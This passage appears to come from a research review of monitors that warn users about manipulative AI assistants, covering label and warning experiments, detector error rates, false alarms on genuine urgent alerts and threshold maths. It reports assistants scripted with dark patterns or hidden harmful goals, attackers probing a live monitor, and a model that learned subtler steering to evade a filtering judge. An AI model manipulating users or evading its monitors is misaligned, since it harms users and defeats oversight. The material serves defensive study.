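Limiting attempts works where the platform can tell who is making them. If the platform shut out an attacker after three flags, a monitor with 90% recall would let at least one version through 27% of the time, compared with 65% for ten unrestricted attempts. A fixed limit would eventually shut out honest businesses too, since a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags about three of every 300 harmless replies. The platform would do better to look at the share of replies flagged. An attacker who tried 100 versions on the live system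 would set off about 90 flags. Some versions would get through, but the flags could lead the platform to the page or account responsible.

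## Whether a warning changes what the user believes and does

A monitor that only warns leaves the decision to the user, so it works only if its warnings change what people believe or do. Online shops and regulators already rely on labels, a simple kind of warning, and several experiments have tested labels on AI assistants.

### "Sponsored" labels and other banners

In the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who got the sales pitch with no warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise, so the labels may still have helped a little.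 The warned group still chose sponsored books far more often than people did in an ordinary search.

The researchers suggest that shoppers took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the assistant's arguments. At the end, the researchers explained that the assistant had been trying to persuade people, and let them swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points, whether or not they had seen labels. This supports the researchers' interpretation, because the labelled group apparently learned something new from the explanation. In some conversations, the assistant also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A label beside a reply is therefore weaker if the assistant knows about it and can explain it away.

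Other labels fail because people already know the information in them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but at least 98% of people in every group already knew they had been talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure that users know they are talking to a chatbot.

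A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

General warnings about an assistant's behaviour have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with an assistant that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the assistant might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Those who saw it trusted the assistant slightly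 less and thought it less objective, but they were not significantly less sure that they were in the right, nor significantly more willing to repair the conflict.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an assistant without reducing its influence, but their figures support this only weakly. The warning banner lowered the assistant's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08. Both changes are small, and only the first was statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that the banner did very little.

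### Noticing and resisting

People can notice that an assistant is steering them and still choose what it favours. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then chose the one they would rather buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one novel without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other.

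Afterwards, 61% said correctly that the assistant had been steering them, and nearly all of these people knew which book it favoured. They were still significantly more likely to choose that book. The researchers had told everyone that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but 39% did not notice the steering, and the effect seemed somewhat stronger among them. Werner and colleagues asked about steering only after people had chosen, so some may have worked it out when asked.

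As with the Harrow suitcase, a biased recommendation may still be a good one, and noticing the bias doesn't give the shopper the information needed to choose differently. A shopper who discounts the assistant's praise of one book still hasn't seen the lively description it could have given of a rival. A warning would probably help more if it came with something to check, such as the shop's full listing.

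### AI Watchdog: warnings during the conversation

*AI Watchdog*, published in August 2026, tested warnings triggered by a monitor. In the experiment, 150 Americans used an assistant running on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The assistant had instructions to use one of five dark patterns in 10 of its 28 replies. The patterns were flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user had not raised, and encouraging something harmful. After each of these replies, the participant made a choice that showed whether they had followed the assistant's suggestion.

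In two of the five groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate model detected a dark pattern. A message named the suspected pattern and asked the participant to reconsider the reply. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to write an answer before continuing. Two more groups read a briefing on dark patterns before the chat but got no warnings during it, and one of them also practised writing a manipulative message. The control group got no help.

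| Help given | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative replies participants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that could be dismissed | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced compliance compared with no help. With 30 people in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 8 to 28 percentage points. The researchers had expected warnings that required a written answer to work best, but detected no extra benefit. The differences between the four kinds of help could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that dismissable warnings work better than a briefing.

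The hotel choice gives the clearest evidence that the warnings helped. The assistant had instructions to call one hotel "a boutique gem" and to describe a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence. Half of the control group chose the "gem", compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. Most of the other choices had no wrong answer. If the assistant complimented someone's taste and then made a suggestion, the study counted accepting it as giving in, even though the suggestion could have been a good one. The researchers also had no group with an honest assistant, so they can't say how many people would have accepted the same suggestions without the flattery.

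Participants could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80% never did. Those who got dismissable warnings flagged about as few replies as the control group, and afterwards they reported no greater awareness of dark patterns. They may have seen no point in flagging a reply that already had a warning, but that wouldn't explain their awareness ratings. They resisted manipulation more than the control group without reporting that they had noticed more of it, whereas participants in Werner's experiment noticed the steering and often followed it. A developer who judged a warning by how many users could identify manipulation might therefore reject one that helps users resist it.

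### How often the dog barked at nothing

The researchers chose the monitor's model from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested each on 90 replies and compared its labels with the script that determined where the dark patterns should appear. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did best, agreeing with the script on 92% of replies. In the experiment itself, agreement fell to about 80%. Some decline was likely, because the best of nine scores on a small test is probably partly due to luck.

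On average, the monitor raised 4 to 5 false alarms per participant over the 18 neutral replies and missed 1 to 1.5 of the 10 scripted dark patterns. In the groups that saw warnings, a little under a third of the warnings appeared on replies meant to be harmless.

GPT-4o wrote the replies live, so some neutral ones might have contained real dark patterns. To check, two of the researchers read 150 replies without knowing which were scripted and which were neutral. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted replies and in only 2 of the 99 neutral ones, so most of the monitor's flags on neutral replies were probably mistakes.

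The two readers agreed with each other on 90.7% of the replies. That sounds impressive, but two people can agree often by chance, especially when most replies are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader found a dark pattern in 47 of the 150 replies, or about 31%. If they had labeled replies at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 57% of them, with both saying yes to about 10% and both saying no to about 47%. Their actual agreement was about 34 percentage points higher, out of a possible 43, which gives a kappa of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

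The correction matters most when manipulation is rare. If two people each flag a different reply out of 100, they agree on 98% of them, but their kappa is slightly below zero because they never agreed that a reply was manipulative.

The dismissable warnings reduced compliance even though nearly a third of them were probably wrong, which is encouraging. However, more than a third of the assistant's replies were manipulative by design. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, about one in 260 warnings from a monitor with the same error rates would be correct, and users would soon have good reason to ignore them.

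### DISARM: naming the tactic and the hidden goal

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, tested a much fuller explanation. The researchers recruited 488 Americans to ask for advice from an assistant adapted from the one in PUPPET. The assistant always had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages.

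About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that added explanations to the chat. After the assistant's third reply, a notice interrupted the conversation to warn that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each reply that contained a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might influence the user and what hidden goal it might serve.

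Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a statement related to their question. Without DISARM, their belief moved an average of 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal on a 100-point scale. With it, the shift was 3.3 points, or 78% less. Some of the difference may come from people not wanting to look gullible after reading that the assistant was manipulating them. The researchers tested all the features together, so they can't tell whether the notice alone would have worked nearly as well as the explanations.

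DISARM also reduced people's trust in the assistant's intentions, which averaged 3.5 out of 7 with the interface and 5.0 without it. It had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the assistant's advice (3.2 versus 4.2). Only 4.6% of the messages from DISARM users challenged the assistant's motives, while 40.5% showed no resistance, although these figures include messages sent before the first warning.

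An explanation during the conversation may do more than a correction afterwards. When the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal at the end, people who had not used DISARM lowered their opinion of the advice but still rated it as more accurate than DISARM users did.

### Where DISARM got its labels

Before each reply, the assistant planned which tactic and which goal to use, if any, and DISARM's interface displayed that plan rather than detecting manipulation from the text. The researchers chose this design to test the effect of accurate explanations separately from the accuracy of a detector. A real monitor would not have access to the assistant's plans, because a business with a hidden goal would be unlikely to share them.

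The researchers had first tried using a language model to label the replies from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies for comparison, and their kappa with each other ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, which is only moderate agreement. The model's kappa with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106. On a yes-or-no question where both answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.106 would mean agreeing on about 55% of replies, compared with 50% by chance.

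The task was harder than the one in *AI Watchdog*. The assistant could choose from 17 tactics, and the researchers had made its manipulation subtler after early testers spotted it without help. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, so the model had no clear standard to match. Detection from text may still be feasible, since Jiang and colleagues got much better results by training detectors on thousands of examples of one narrowly defined behaviour. The 78% reduction shows how much accurate explanations can help, but nobody has yet built a text monitor that can supply them.

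The two experiments show that warnings can protect people from a manipulative assistant, but not how the same warnings would affect trust in an honest one, because every participant in both had a manipulative assistant. The warnings may simply have made participants suspicious of everything, and such participants would have scored as well as those who had learned to recognise manipulation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 400-person test of ways to curb reliance on AI, and concludes from it that added friction can reduce reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

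### Labelling, explaining and blocking

The best direct comparison between labelling and explaining comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, because all their participants talked to the same chatbot. Labelling it as an AI had no measurable effect, while revealing its instructions halved the chatbot's effect. The results from DISARM also suggest that explaining works better than labelling. But in both cases, the explanation came from the assistant's own instructions or plans.

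A law could make operators disclose those instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the European Union's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and to explain how they chose their audience if they used personal data to target it. An operator could still describe its goals misleadingly, so the researchers want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Disclosure wouldn't help against planted text, because the operator doesn't know about the attacker's instructions either.

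A monitor without access to the instructions can still explain what is visible in the reply. It could highlight a sentence and explain that it uses the customer's money worries as a reason to buy, without guessing who benefits. The user could then check the explanation against the reply, which they can't do with a warning that gives no explanation or a claim about a hidden goal.

Neither experiment tested blocking. If the monitor in *AI Watchdog* had blocked replies, each participant would have lost about four of the 18 neutral replies, and about one of the ten manipulative replies would still have got through. A user can dismiss a mistaken warning in a few seconds, so warnings suit a monitor with that error rate better than blocking does. Blocking makes more sense for a fake login page, where one mistake by the user can do serious harm and a program can check where the link leads.

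Users can also change the reply instead of reacting to it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short prompts that users can add to a request when an operator has told the assistant to favour sponsored products. The most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table puts the alternatives side by side, which makes it harder for an assistant to praise one product at length and barely describe the rest. A browser extension could add such a prompt to every shopping question without first detecting manipulation. An operator that expected this could tell its assistant to leave the best competing product out of the table, and the user would then need another source to find out what was missing.

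## What monitoring costs when the alert is genuine

Neither AI Watchdog nor DISARM tested how a warning affects honest advice. An honest assistant sometimes has to be urgent and authoritative, for example when telling a user to go to hospital now, stop a bank transfer, change a password or avoid mixing two medicines. A monitor that scores pressure will tend to rate such replies highly.

A monitor that flags a genuine warning from the assistant can do damage in four ways. It can block the reply, or delay it while a second model or a person checks it. It can attach a warning that makes the user doubt advice they should follow. And if the developer trains the assistant on the monitor's verdicts, the assistant can learn to write "you may want to get that looked at" instead of "call an ambulance", because the monitor flags the softer sentence less often. Softening is the hardest to notice, since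 it leaves no flags in the log.

### Wildfire warnings removed as spam

The clearest evidence on blocking and delay comes from social media. *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* (2024), a Washington Post investigation carried by the Bend Bulletin, collected more than 40 examples of Facebook removing emergency posts during at least 20 fires and a hurricane. Many of the posts linked to official sources such as the US Forest Service. Facebook told the users they had tried to get likes, follows, shares or views in a misleading way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 796* attributes the removals to Facebook's AI moderation system.

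Danilla Sands, who runs an emergency news group with 37,000 members, posted about evacuations during a fast-moving fire in Ukiah, California. About half an hour later, panicked residents were asking her which neighbourhoods were in danger, and she found her post was gone. Her second post stayed up, but by then 35 minutes had passed. Less than 20 minutes after another fire started nearby, firefighters were evacuating hundreds of people.

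These examples show that a filter can stop a true and important message from an official source, and that the sender may not find out until somebody asks where it went. We can't tell from them how often Facebook removed genuine warnings. The removals mostly affected posts with links, so the filter may not have reacted to urgent wording.

The removals also changed what people were willing to post. Angela Oakley, a manager at the American Red Cross, said she had stopped sharing valuable information during emergencies because she was afraid of losing her page. Oakley knew she was holding back, but an assistant trained to avoid flags could become less forthcoming without anyone deciding that it should.

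### Genuine notices that people take for phishing

People already report harmless messages as suspicious, which is the mistake a tone-based monitor would make. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees of a large bank had reported as suspicious over about 15 months. An outside company checked each email, found no threat in 34.8% and classed 26.1% as malicious. Most of the rest were simulated phishing emails from the bank itself.

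One genuine email caused a peak in reports of harmless emails. It told employees that their passwords had expired and gave them 60 minutes to change them. Reporting an email with the bank's button also moved it to the bin, so an employee who reported this one would have had to wait for the verdict and then retrieve the email, perhaps after the hour was up.

Time pressure appeared in 80% of the harmless emails that employees reported and 72% of the malicious ones, so it would not have helped the outside company sort the reports. These figures don't show how common time pressure is in the bank's ordinary mail, because employees had already picked out the emails that looked suspicious.

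Text messages seem to arouse even more suspicion. In *Understanding Influences on SMS Phishing Detection*, Timko, Hernandez Castillo and Rahman showed 187 people screenshots of nine real and seven fake texts. Participants were right about 67.1% of the fake messages but only 43.6% of the real ones. *Mitigating Smishing* (2024) cites a study by Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum in which 76.5% of participants judged simulated real messages to be fake. Participants did not show such distrust in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, where they judged about three in four emails correctly, whether phishing or genuine.

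In all these studies, the messages came from companies, colleagues or strangers. Users might trust their own assistant more, and so be more willing to follow its urgent instructions. A monitor's warning could reduce that trust, as DISARM did. That was appropriate for an assistant with a harmful goal, but it would be harmful if the assistant had just told someone to stop a fraudulent transfer.

### More suspicion or better judgement

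Whether anti-phishing training helps with genuine alerts depends on what people learn from it. They may become better at telling phishing from honest mail, or they may just become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, measures the ability to tell the two apart as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is recall and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate, both measured for a person instead of a monitor. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of message apart has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are.

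Suppose an employee calls 60% of phishing emails and 20% of genuine ones phishing, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. After a training course, the figures are 80% and 40%. The employee now catches a third more phishing, but d′ is still about 1.1 because the employee has only become more suspicious. If false alarms had stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to about 1.7. Timko and colleagues' participants had a d′ of only about 0.3, assuming they called every message either real or fake.

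Some evidence suggests that training often makes people more suspicious. At the bank, reports of harmless emails rose during and after a wave of simulated phishing, while reports of malicious emails did not. This isn't conclusive, because the number of malicious emails reported also depends on how many arrive, and the password email caused part of the later rise. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* tested training through a voice assistant and found that it significantly changed judgements of five of 14 phishing emails and none of 14 legitimate ones. Participants in each group were too suspicious of the legitimate emails. One rejected a genuine message from a mayor's office because the office was a sign of "authority", an error we would expect from someone who has learned to look for cues.

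In a study by Canfield and colleagues, cited in *SoK*, the 2022 review of research on phishing victims, people who expected worse consequences treated more emails as phishing. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, simulated the costs and benefits of different ways to reduce phishing risk. They estimated a greater net benefit from making people more cautious than from making them better at telling phishing from genuine emails. That may be right for an office inbox, where distrusting a genuine email often wastes a few minutes, but it would be a poor guide to messages about chest pain, where distrusting a genuine warning could cause serious harm.

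### Emergencies that chatbots understate

Softening would matter most where an assistant's advice is already not urgent enough. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, collecting 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

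In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the system recommended waiting for a doctor's assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of those 33 responses, 28 concerned a severe asthma attack and 5 concerned a dangerous complication of diabetes. In one asthma case, the system identified a warning sign of failing breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such mistakes in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

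The 52% therefore rests on only two conditions, and it also depends on the form of the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency cases to six other models. With the original multiple-choice format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the models answered a patient's message instead, the figure was 50% for answers in ordinary prose and 21% for single-letter answers to the same message. Every prose answer counted as a failure told the patient to get seen the same day, and many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department at once if a blood test came back high.

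Other studies found fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), chatbots understated 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent systems in August, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Depending on the system, 93% to 100% of responses to emergencies sent the patient to the emergency department, but 3.1% of all responses contained a dangerous error, such as advice that could delay care. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (September 2026), three chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough in 10% to 22% of responses.

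Chatbots more often overstate urgency than understate it. Of the 786 wrong answers that Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded, 763 were too urgent and the other 23 were missed emergencies. Some softening might therefore make more answers correct, but it would probably also add to the missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that too little urgency can delay life-saving treatment, while too much mainly adds to the demand for care.

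These studies tested chatbots without an output monitor, so they don't show whether training on a monitor's verdicts would make advice less urgent, though it plausibly could. When Williams and colleagues filtered training data with a judge, their model stopped producing the lies the judge detected and learned a subtler way to steer users. If a judge instead removed honest but forceful advice, the model would learn from the milder replies that remained. In the asthma case, a small change in wording could turn "go now" into "see a doctor within 48 hours".

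Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that an automatic safeguard in ChatGPT Health behaved erratically. The safeguard, a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line, appeared for only 4 of 14 case descriptions involving suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. An output monitor that works on short test messages could fail in a similar way when a user pastes in a medical record.

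### Too many alarms

Hospital staff who hear many false alarms can become slow to respond to real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Computer users show a related effect called habituation, in which they pay less attention to a familiar warning even if it is usually right. Genuine security messages can be tiresome too. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) notes that people can find notices about new logins burdensome, even though they are meant to protect them.

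A monitor's false alarms could therefore make users slower to act on the assistant's own alerts as well as the monitor's warnings, especially if both appear in the same window and look alike. Many of the assistant's alerts will be wrong even without a monitor. In the urology test, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised every emergency but sent 4% of the other cases to the emergency department. If only one health question in 100 described an emergency, about one in five of the model's emergency alerts would be right. That rate may be acceptable for a possible stroke, but a monitor's warnings would give users even more alerts to doubt.

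The triage studies used written cases, so they can't show how quickly real users would tire of an assistant's alerts. AI Watchdog tested repeated warnings on real users, but only during a single session. To measure alarm fatigue, researchers would need to follow people for weeks and then see how they respond to a genuine alert.

### Why one threshold cannot serve both

Developers can decide when to flag a reply by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the reply is manipulative. If the monitor flags the reply, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't flag the reply, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. The monitor should therefore flag the reply only if

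p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose an assistant tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Assume that if the advice is manipulative and the monitor misses it, the needless call costs $1,000, and that if the advice is honest and the monitor attaches a warning, one user in 50 stays at home and suffers harm averaging $500,000. A false alarm then costs $10,000 on average. For a shopping tip about headphones, assume that a miss wastes $40 and a false alarm takes up $1 worth of the user's attention. The table uses these invented costs and adds a reply that tells someone with a head injury to stay at home, for which a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $1,000.

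| Reply | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Flag if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call an ambulance now" | $1,000 | $10,000 | 91% |
| "Buy these headphones today" | $40 | $1 | 2.4% |
| "Sleep it off at home" | $10,000 | $1,000 | 9% |

A single threshold of 50% would be wrong for both the ambulance advice and the headphones tip. If the ambulance advice had a 60% chance of being manipulative, the monitor would flag it at an expected cost of $4,000, compared with $600 for letting it through. If the headphones tip had a 20% chance, the monitor would let it through at an expected cost of $8, compared with 80 cents for flagging it.

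The two medical replies show that a developer can't set one threshold for each subject either, because one sends the user towards help and the other away from it. The latter, which Jiang and colleagues got from Gemini 3.6 Flash, advised rest in a dark room after a head injury. It was soothing, so a monitor that looked for urgency would have missed it.

The threshold also depends on what the monitor does. If it blocked the ambulance advice instead of adding a warning, more users would stay at home. If one in five did, a false alarm would cost $100,000 and the threshold would rise to 99%. The formula also assumes that a flag prevents all the harm from a manipulative reply. With the most effective warnings in AI Watchdog, the share of steered suggestions that people followed fell by only about a quarter. If a flag prevented a quarter of the harm, the threshold would rise to 98% for the ambulance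 and 9% for the headphones.

A text monitor could almost never justify flagging the ambulance advice. Suppose one such reply in 1,000 is manipulative. To justify a flag, the monitor would have to raise that chance to 91%, which would take evidence about 10,000 times as common in manipulative replies as in honest ones. Jiang and colleagues' best detector gave a ratio of roughly 20. For the headphones, with the same base rate, a ratio of about 25 would be enough for a flag.

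These calculations need p to be calibrated. For example, about 60% of the replies that a monitor scores at 60% should be manipulative. A developer can't assume that a language model's own estimates are calibrated. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked their chatbots how confident they were, 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 missed emergencies.

### Checking the claim instead of the tone

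A monitor could avoid many false alarms by checking whether an urgent claim is true. If an assistant warns against mixing two medicines, the monitor can look them up in a drug interaction database. If the assistant says a bank has stopped a payment, a monitor with access to the bank's records can check the payment's status. The monitor would then count a forceful tone against a reply only if the claim failed the check or could not be confirmed.

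Symptoms are harder to check. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 50 clinicians rated psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time. The three physicians who set the correct answers for the ChatGPT Health test worked from published guidelines and agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.90. Even so, a clinician who later reviewed the asthma cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think they clearly required the emergency department. A monitor should therefore dispute advice to seek urgent care only for a good reason, such as a contradicted fact.

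### Pointing to an independent channel

A monitor can also help the user check an alert without indicating whether it is genuine. The standard advice for suspicious bank texts is to call the bank directly instead of using the links in the message (Fortune, 2017). For an alert like Northbank's, the monitor could add a line telling the customer to call the number on their card. The call would take a few minutes, and a customer with a fake alert would reach the real bank. If a miss costs £640 and the customer's time on the call is worth £2, the line is worth adding whenever the chance that the alert is fake exceeds about 0.3%, so the monitor could add it to almost every alert about a payment.

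Many people won't check a message unless checking is easy. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants chose to seek more information about only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones. The interface should therefore show the bank's phone number or a button for its app, taken from the company's own records and not from the reply. This works better for money and passwords than for medical emergencies, since someone with chest pain should not have to confirm the advice before calling an ambulance. In an emergency, the monitor could silently check that the number in the reply is the official emergency number.

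### Exempting verified alerts

A company could exempt some alerts from the monitor. For example, a bank might send its assistant a digitally signed message about a suspicious payment, and a program could verify the signature before showing the message. The text monitor would then not need to assess the message's tone.

But attackers will imitate whatever the monitor exempts. According to the newspaper To Vima, about 280 million people in the United States received data breach notices in one year, and criminals now send fake notices because people expect real ones. If a monitor exempted every reply that looked like a security alert, it would let through the fake account notice in ChatGPhish. The exemption must depend on a signature or another record that an attacker can't forge by putting text on a web page. Even then, the program should verify the exact wording and the link, or an attacker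 could attach a malicious link to a genuine alert.

An assistant's own medical advice has no outside issuer that could sign it, but a developer could instead exempt a narrow kind of reply that would do little harm if someone imitated it. For example, the monitor might never block or delay a reply that tells the user to call the official emergency number, as long as it contains no other number, link or request for payment. An attacker who copied that form exactly could still do harm by causing a needless emergency call, but could not use it to steal a password.

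### Testing on genuine urgent messages

A monitor's average false-positive rate can be low even when it wrongly flags many urgent replies. Suppose 1% of an assistant's harmless replies are urgent, and the monitor wrongly flags half of these but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is only about 0.6%. A developer should therefore test urgent replies separately. The developer would need to test about 300 different genuine alerts, with no false positives, to be 95% confident that the monitor flags fewer than 1% of such replies.

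The test can start from the cases written for triage studies, but it should use full replies to ordinary messages and include conditional advice such as "go now if the pain spreads". It should also include bank alerts, password notices and warnings about medicines, each with a fake counterpart, so that a monitor can't pass by never flagging urgent messages. The developer should record how long each check delays the reply. If the developer uses the monitor's verdicts in training, it should also compare the assistant's emergency advice before and after, because softened advice would not show up as false alarms.

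Such a test would still not show what people do after seeing a warning. To find out, researchers could give participants an invented scenario in which an honest assistant raises an urgent and correct alert. They could attach a warning to the alert for half the participants, then compare how many in each group follow the advice and how quickly.
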